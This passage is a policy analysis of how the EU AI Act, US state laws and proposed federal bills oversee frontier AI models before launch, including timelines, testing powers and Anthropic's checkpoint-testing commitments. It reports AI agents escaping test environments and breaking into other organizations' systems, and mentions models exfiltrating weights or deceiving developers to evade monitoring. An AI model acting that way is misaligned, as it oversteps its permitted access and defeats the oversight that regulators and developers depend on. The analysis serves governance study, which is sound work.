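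The 3 × 10^26 FLOP run described earlier lasts 100 days and passes 10^25 FLOP on the fourth day. Suppose the company approves the plan 60 days before training begins, intends to launch in the EU, and takes all the time the rules allow. Suppose it has also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the voluntary rulebook that most leading developers use to show that they comply, and is writing its first safety framework, the policy that describes how it assesses and reduces risks.

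| Day | What happens | What the AI Office gets |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | The company approves the plan and its compute estimate; the two weeks start | Nothing yet |
| −46 | Last day to notify | The estimate and how the company made it |
| −18 | Last day to confirm the safety framework, four weeks after the notice | The framework, within five business days |
| 0 | Pre-training begins, and with it the model's lifecycle | Nothing automatic |
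| 3 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP, and the model enters the systemic-risk class | Nothing more; the notice already covers this |
| 3 to 190 | The company runs its own evaluations at points it has chosen | Nothing automatic, apart from reports of serious incidents |
| 100 | Pre-training ends and post-training begins | Nothing automatic |
| 190 | The company launches the model | A model report, with the risk assessment and test results |

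The notice arrives 236 days, or nearly eight months, before launch, but the first detailed account of what the model can do may not arrive until launch day. In between, the AI Office has to request any further information it wants.

The Commission gets much less warning if the company settles its compute estimate only on the first day of the training run. The company could then lawfully notify on day 14, when training compute would already total 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the threshold. The Commission would still learn of the model months before launch, but only after training had begun.

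### Duties between the notice and the launch

A provider must continuously assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which the European Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

Article 55 contains the main duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardized methods and current tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
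- It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that come from the model's development as well as from its launch or use.
- It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and other attacks.

All four duties can matter before launch. For example, the European Commission counts a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. By contrast, a company must provide documentation to businesses that build on its model and publish a summary of the training data only if it launches the model.

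The lifecycle rule leaves some doubt about exactly when the heavier duties start. A provider must comply once its model enters the systemic-risk class, which happens when the compute total passes 10^25. The run in the table reaches that point three days after training starts, but a 100-day run ending at 1.1 × 10^25 reaches it only on day 91. In the second case, the provider would have notified months earlier but could argue that Article 55 did not apply during most of the run. The Commission's emphasis on the whole lifecycle weighs against that argument, but its guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

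Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch. It must then give the AI Office the framework within five business days. The model report is due by launch, but the AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The framework covers the company's general approach and often exists already, so it may contain little about the new model. Officials can read the test results in the model report.

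The Code also requires signatories to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at set points during development. They can define these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much inference compute it uses, or which tools and permissions it has. For example, a company could test every time compute doubled and again before its own staff started using the model. Signatories must describe and justify their choices in the framework. They must also complete a full risk assessment before launch, normally with independent outside evaluators, although the Code allows exceptions, for instance if a company cannot find qualified ones.

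This is the closest the EU system comes to routine checkpoint testing, but the company chooses the testing points and runs the tests. The AI Office can see from the framework whether the points are too far apart, and can object. It doesn't automatically receive results when the company gets them, so officials might not learn of a worrying result from the second month of training until they receive the model report.

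Companies that have not signed the Code must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show compliance in some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout the models' lifecycle, which gives companies a reason to sign. The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

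### When the AI Office can test a model itself

A notice places the model in a class that developers must test themselves, but a government test requires a separate decision by the AI Office. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

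Since August 10, 2026, a further regulation has specified how these evaluations work. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission's decision must state what access it wants and by when. The Commission can ask for far more access than an ordinary customer has, including the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during use. It can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, which would let testers work with a version without public safeguards.

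The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can require it to switch off logging that would show what the testers did, so that it cannot use the logs to train its next model to pass the tests. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. When choosing them, it must consider any contract they have had with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to a choice if it gives reasons.

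On paper, these powers are much stronger than the voluntary agreements in the United States and Britain. The AI Office can probably use them before a model launches, since the Commission's guidelines mention access requests throughout the lifecycle. But it has to justify each evaluation, and a compute figure would be a weaker basis than an incident, an alert from the experts or a company's refusal to answer questions.

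The AI Office's capacity is another constraint. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is somewhat more than CAISI's entire staff, but these employees also have to read frameworks and model reports, follow up on incidents and deal with companies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

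Developers have had to notify the Commission of new systemic-risk models since August 2, 2025. Those already training or planning such a model had until August 16 of that year. Developers of models launched before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties by demanding information, ordering evaluations or imposing fines until August 2, 2026.

The AI omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, did not delay that date. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends on what people use the AI for. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), those rules were postponed to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The notification procedure also appears unchanged, since the European Commission's *Article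 52* page, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026 and marks the omnibus amendments, shows no amendments to that article.

The AI Office's first tool of choice is regular technical discussions with developers, and it may use its formal powers if those are not enough, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page. It had held such discussions for a year before it gained the power to compel answers. Three weeks after that, on August 24, 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have had a working list of those providers.

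The best-known cases began with accidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of testing environments and broke into other organizations' systems. In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that providers needed to get their most advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described requests to leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions covered whether models run in environments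 they cannot break out of.

In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers, so it had apparently not yet used Article 92 to test either company's models. The reports also don't suggest that a late or missing compute notice played any part. The Commission sent its questions because the companies had themselves disclosed the break-ins.

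Outsiders cannot check how well notification is working, because the notices are confidential. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to protection for trade secrets, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have done so. A published list would at least let researchers and employees notice if a model was missing. No Commission page reports a designation, although some unreliable websites describe a supposed one from 2026.

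### Which models the duty does not reach

The duty binds providers, and a company based anywhere in the world becomes a provider by putting a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Taken alone, that exclusion seems to conflict with a duty to notify before training. The European Commission avoids the conflict by looking at the developer's plans, and its guidelines refer to companies that train a model "with a view to placing it on the market".

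The Commission therefore gets early notice of models developers intend to launch in the EU. A company that trained a model without planning to launch it there could say it had no duty to notify. If it changed its mind after training, the notice might arrive only shortly before launch, and the Commission would lose the months of warning that make the duty useful. An outsider would have trouble proving what the company intended when training began.

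The same exclusion is at the center of the dispute over the escaped agents. Lawyers told reporters in October that it puts testing before launch outside the Act's scope, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's argument is much stronger for a model that the company later launches in the EU than for one it never launches, because the duty to assess risks covers the whole lifecycle.

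The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market, even if it is only used internally, when it is used for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A large model that a bank trained itself and used to decide on loans in France would clearly count. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for its developer's public chatbot might count too, depending on how strictly one reads "essential". A model that only runs experiments to help design its successor probably would not, at least until the successor became a product. The Commission says that such cases need individual assessment, so for now a developer can decide that its own internal use doesn't count, and the Commission may never learn of the case.

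## American laws and bills whose duties begin at training or internal use

The United States required companies to report planned training runs before the EU did, but the duty lasted less than fifteen months. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that apply partly before launch, and several federal proposals would go further. Most of them cover a developer once it starts a large run, but none requires it to tell the government about the run.

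### The federal reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a powerful general model with potential military or other dangerous uses. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and biological models above the lower threshold mentioned earlier.

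A company had to report any ongoing or planned training, how it was protecting that training against theft and sabotage, who held the model's weights, and the results of its adversarial tests. These duties applied whether or not the company launched the model. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 chips of the H100 class, so the government could have learned of the hardware before anyone decided what to train on it.

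The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defense. This power to collect information let officials ask questions about a training run but did not let them stop one.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter. A company would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

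Quarterly reporting would have given the bureau more warning of some runs than of others. Suppose that on May 2 a company approved the 100-day run described earlier, and began it on July 1. Its notice would have been due on July 15, two weeks into training. Its detailed answers could have arrived in mid-August, after the run had passed 10^26 operations. If the company had approved the same run in March, its notice would have been due on April 15.

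President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and undo whatever conflicted with his new policy. The Commerce Department never finalized the quarterly rule, so no company had to file under it. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 concerns review before release, so it does not restore the duty.

### What state laws require before launch

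California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. A year before signing it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut a model down before training it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

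SB 53 covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using, or intending to use, more than 10^26 operations. Because intent counts, a company can be covered on the first day of a training run. But the law does not require the company to tell the state that training has started, so this early coverage matters only if a later event requires a report.

One of the two kinds of report that can come before a launch is a summary of risks from internal use, which only large developers have to send. They send it to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer only has to summarize assessments it has made, so it will have little to report if it has done few.

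The law also requires every covered developer, whatever its revenue, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported hurt when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, so an incident like that would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer. The law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face little consequence for failing to report.

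New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite much of it to follow SB 53. The act differs from SB 53 mainly in setting a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, and in requiring large developers to register with the state. Registration has already opened, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the audits are yearly, a company can't avoid them by delaying a launch.

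| Law | Compute test | Revenue test for a large developer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |

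*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, describes the law as a way to gather evidence. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims. The checking is still the weaker part, and the report concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 does not give the state a right to test models itself.

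### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June.

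The bill covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition includes risks from developing and storing a model as well as deploying it.

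A company becomes a "frontier developer" if it has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model with more than 10^26 operations. Which further duties apply depends on the company's size.

| Tier | Money test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report incidents; publish a transparency report on deployment |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also register; publish a safety framework; have a yearly audit; send summaries of internal-use risk |
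| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed outside body for continuing assessment |

A company must meet both the research spending and revenue tests to move up a tier, so one that spends heavily but has little revenue stays in the lowest tier. The revenue test for large developers is still much easier to meet than California's, since $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year. Cosponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026).

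Exactly when coverage begins is less clear. SB 53 refers to the compute a developer "intends to use", but the FRONTIER Act lacks that phrase and defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a strict reading, the developer of the 100-day run would become a frontier developer only on day 33, when the total passes that threshold. The words "initiated the training of" would then add almost nothing, so a court might well prefer the broader reading. The sponsors could settle this by copying SB 53's phrase.

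A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to review the compute threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account. The official could only raise the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as explained earlier. One sufficiently large model brings a company into the class, but most of the duties apply only to its models above 10^26 operations. A company could therefore leave its smaller models out of its summaries of internal use, however capable they were.

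### Duties that would begin before deployment

Registration is the earliest of these duties. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The duty would start a year after the bill became law, or 90 days after the company first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later.

The statement would contain the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three people to contact, but nothing about models, planned runs or compute. A company would renew it every year, or sooner if its details changed, but would not have to update it when it started training a new model. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered companies, so officials would at least know whom to ask. The specific penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, while the general penalty for breaking the bill's reporting duties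 is up to $1 million a day.

Every three months, large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. The Under Secretary would have to agree to any different schedule, whereas California lets a developer choose one on its own. The developer would still assess the risks itself and decide what to put in the summary.

The incident duty is stronger than California's. Every frontier developer, however small, would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. Theft of weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, cited a model's escape from its developer's test environment that same week as something that "shouldn't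 stay behind closed doors". The bill would cover such an escape if the model was above the compute line.

The important duty to publish a transparency report would still begin only with deployment. A developer would have to publish the report, including its risk assessments and their results, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publication, but would have to send the report to the Under Secretary immediately. It would not have to publish a transparency report for a model it only used internally.

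### Outside assessment of the largest developers

The bill would require a very large developer to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. The assessment expressly covers internal use. The organization would be entitled to access staff, systems and unredacted records, subject to the developer's reasonable security rules.

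None of these assessments requires a launch. The outside body decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. If new information or an unexpected capability convinces it that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

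This comes closer than any state law to regular outside scrutiny of unreleased models, although the bill does not require anyone to test them. To get a license, each assessor would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary would have to find adequate. One assessor might test a new checkpoint every month, while another might mostly read the developer's own results. Assessors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. They could still lose their license for missing a serious problem, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how willing the Commerce Department was to revoke licenses.

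The assessments would also take time to begin. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers already in the top tier would have a year from the first license to retain an assessor. Even if officials issued that license as soon as the rules were due, the first report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law.

### Emergency orders that can stop development

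Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover every frontier developer, including those too small to be subject to the bill's other duties. It is the only part of the bill that would let officials halt training.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to allow them. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supports the order.

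Suppose a company receives an order on day 0 and requests a hearing on day 10. A decision is due by day 40, and the provisional order expires on day 45. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before then. That order lasts 90 days, until about day 135, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

The company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. So a mistaken order could halt a company's most important project for up to 45 days before a judge considered whether the evidence justified it. The sponsors evidently accept that risk because a court process before the order might take too long to prevent the harm.

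Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean up to 10 years in prison. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. That would stop a developer from getting around a suspension by distilling the model into a smaller one.

An order to stop training would still depend on someone telling the Secretary about the danger. For the largest companies, the outside assessor should do that. For the others, the Secretary would rely on quarterly summaries, incident reports and employees who speak up. Since the bill does not require notice of a planned run, a smaller company could be well into training before officials had any reason to investigate.

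### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is aimed at, though the word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing laws would survive. The ban would have lasted three years in the June discussion draft, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The version in H.R. 9925 has no end date.

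The bill also does not delay that ban, although several federal duties would begin later. Frameworks and registration would become compulsory a year after enactment, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. For some months, developers might therefore have no duties to California in these areas and very few to the federal government. Once the federal duties took effect, though, officials would get faster incident reports than California requires, along with outside assessments and a power to stop development that SB 53 lacks.

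None of this is close to becoming law. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), records no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor as of mid-September. Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, were then leading a bipartisan push for House leaders to act immediately. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

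### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the government run tests itself, unlike the FRONTIER Act. The Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, would set up a program of standardized and classified tests for dangers such as loss of control or use of a model as a weapon.

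Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, give the department their code, training data and weights. The department could in principle ask for these while a model was still in training, but it would first need to know about the model, which is the circular problem described earlier. A public register like the one in the FRONTIER Act would help, since officials could at least send the same question to every company on the list.

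The bill also bars developers from deploying a system until they have met these obligations, so most companies would in practice have to cooperate by their planned launch date. The ban would not put pressure on a company with no plans to launch, but that company could still be fined at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part.

The ban on deployment would apply only to developers that refuse to cooperate with the tests, so a developer that took part and got an alarming result could still lawfully launch the model. The department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within about a year, and Congress would then decide whether officials should be able to block a model for being too dangerous. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. It lapses on the same date as the FRONTIER Act.

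### The draft that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its frontier models, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's article. The trigger for testing would therefore be the passage of time, as in the FRONTIER Act. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

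The evaluators would not need a license. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that they could certify themselves and the department would never gain the power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, so the draft was weaker on this point than the policy it was meant to carry out.

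Under the draft, only a federal court could stop a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would first have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

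The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, Hashim reports, and would have to consider how an order blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary can suspend the model first and has to justify the decision afterwards if the company asks for a hearing.

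*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the role of the courts. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. A hostile administration could indeed use that power to punish a company it disliked, and a judge would be some protection. Cimino also agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power.

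Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously but thinks the draft gets the order wrong. He thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent. He points out that even under occupational safety law, which Cimino had offered as a comparison, officials can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the company. The department would also need evidence to take to the judge, and its only inside information would probably come from an evaluator the company had chosen.

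The draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in a few areas that matter before launch because they concern what happens inside a laboratory. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automating AI research.

Anthropic has said it will rewrite the section on overriding state laws. Cimino wanted it to be clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. The draft is still a set of suggestions to a few congressional offices and has not been introduced as a bill. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive was again publicly urging Congress to regulate frontier developers by the start of December, but his proposals had been poorly received outside the company.

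## Testing checkpoints during training

A government notified of a planned training run learns that a powerful model may be coming, but not what the model will be able to do. The earliest direct evidence of that comes from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, because testers can run them while training continues. Under a checkpoint trigger, a developer would have to test a copy, or let outsiders test it, each time training reached an agreed point.

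None of the laws and bills described so far sets those points, and the EU's Code of Practice leaves the choice to each company. Most of the experience with checkpoint tests therefore comes from developers' voluntary policies, especially Anthropic's.

### How a checkpoint test works

For a test, engineers copy a checkpoint to separate machines and record how much training it has had.

A copy of a model saved midway through pre-training is hard to test as it stands. It has learned to continue text, so it may answer a question with more questions. It also tends to perform below its potential, because developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights toward the end of a run, and this last stage noticeably improves the model.

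Testers therefore have to add a short version of post-training. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as expert prompts or software that takes the model through a task in steps. They were to test versions without safety training, because someone might steal the weights and remove that training.

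Simple tests usually come first. In the original version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a multiple-choice test, followed by a more thorough evaluation only if the model did well. Its test for autonomy used tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. The model got ten attempts at each task and passed the task if it succeeded at least once. Passing half the tasks counted as a warning sign. Anthropic chose this lenient standard because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time, but such a model would still fail all ten attempts at a task about 35% of the time.

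Testers then have to read the transcripts to find out why the model failed, because a refusal or a broken tool can look like a lack of ability in the final score. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment, and the decision based on it, within about a month.

The developer's staff normally test checkpoints on the company's machines. Outsiders can help design the tasks, as ARC Evals (now METR) did for Anthropic in 2023. They can also test a checkpoint themselves if the company gives them access.

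### Where to place the tests

A rule could schedule tests at equal intervals in the training run, each time compute grows by a fixed multiple, or at stages such as the end of pre-training. The argument for multiples is that a model's general ability tends to rise with the proportional increase in compute rather than the absolute increase. Going from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP improves a model roughly as much as going from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26, although the second step takes ten times as much compute.

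Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP over 100 days at a steady rate. That would take about 290,000 H100-class chips at the 40% utilization assumed earlier. Tests at every fourfold increase from 10^25 FLOP would fall on the days below. The last two columns assume that each test takes 30 days and training continues during it.

| Compute at the test | Day | Compute when the results arrive | Growth during the test |
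|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 31-fold |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 8.5-fold |
| 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 16 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.9-fold |
| 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 64 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1.5-fold |

The first two tests give almost no warning if they take a month. By the time testers report on the day-1 checkpoint, the run has passed the next two testing points. Early tests therefore have to be quick and automated, or the developer has to pause training. Unless the rule also required a test at the end of pre-training, none would happen there, because this run never reaches the next fourfold step at 2.56 × 10^27.

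Four tests spaced evenly through the run would fall on days 25, 50, 75 and 100. Compute would grow 25-fold from 10^25 FLOP before the first test, but only by a third between the last two. Even spacing is easy to schedule, but it means no tests take place while the model is improving fastest.

Testing only at the end of each stage is practical because everyone in the company knows when pre-training ends, and the model is then fairly stable. But in this example the first result would arrive a month after pre-training ended. Reinforcement learning can also go on for months, and a developer can choose how many stages to divide it into. A sensible rule would probably combine tests at multiples of compute with one at the end of pre-training and another after post-training.

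Many of the early tests would be unnecessary for an experienced developer. Under Anthropic's rule, the next test came after a fourfold increase in effective compute over the last model it had fully tested. A company that had tested a model at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore next test at 6.4 × 10^26 if its training methods stayed the same. If better methods had made each operation twice as effective, it would reach the fourfold increase at 3.2 × 10^26, on day 32 instead of day 64.

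Effective compute is harder for a regulator to check than a count of operations. Anthropic defined a fourfold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tests equal to what four times the training compute would have brought, and said that how to measure this was an open research question. Epoch AI's attempt to infer compute from benchmark scores, described earlier, was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is more than half of a fourfold step. A developer comparing its own similar models should get more accurate estimates, but it would also choose the tests. In case those tests understate a model's improvement, a regulator could also require testing at every fourfold increase in raw compute.

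### Anthropic's fourfold rule from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. If a model passed the alarm level and the necessary security was not ready, the company would pause training.

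Anthropic deliberately set the alarm below the level it was worried about. It aimed for a sixfold margin, meaning that a model would need six times as much effective compute to go from setting off the alarm to being dangerous. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm at one test and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next. It is then two-thirds of the way to the dangerous level, which it would reach if compute grew by another half while testers worked. In the 100-day run above, only the last test would finish before compute grew that much.

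The rule proved hard to follow exactly. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that in one area it had not designed them to establish the sixfold margin. It responded by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. It also dropped the sixfold figure but kept the fourfold rule, which it now used to decide whether a model needed a full assessment.

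| Period | What set off a full round of tests or a report | Fixed margin |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Sixfold |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of later improvements | None |
| Since February 2026 | A public Risk Report every three to six months, with updates for some new models | None |

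Anthropic dropped the rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the rule appears only in the list of past changes. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed. Neither duty depends on how far training has progressed, so training could pass any number of fourfold steps without a report if nobody uses the checkpoints.

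Anthropic's broader reason for the rewrite is that one company's pause may not make the world safer if less careful competitors carry on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), accepts that it is better for a company to admit limits than to retain promises it won't follow. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

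Anthropic still tests unfinished models. Its 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the first released version of its Mythos model, has a section on "iterative model evaluations". But Anthropic no longer publicly promises to test at particular points. A government that wanted testing at set points would now have to require it, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the rule should allow more time for good tests than Anthropic's 2023 promise did.

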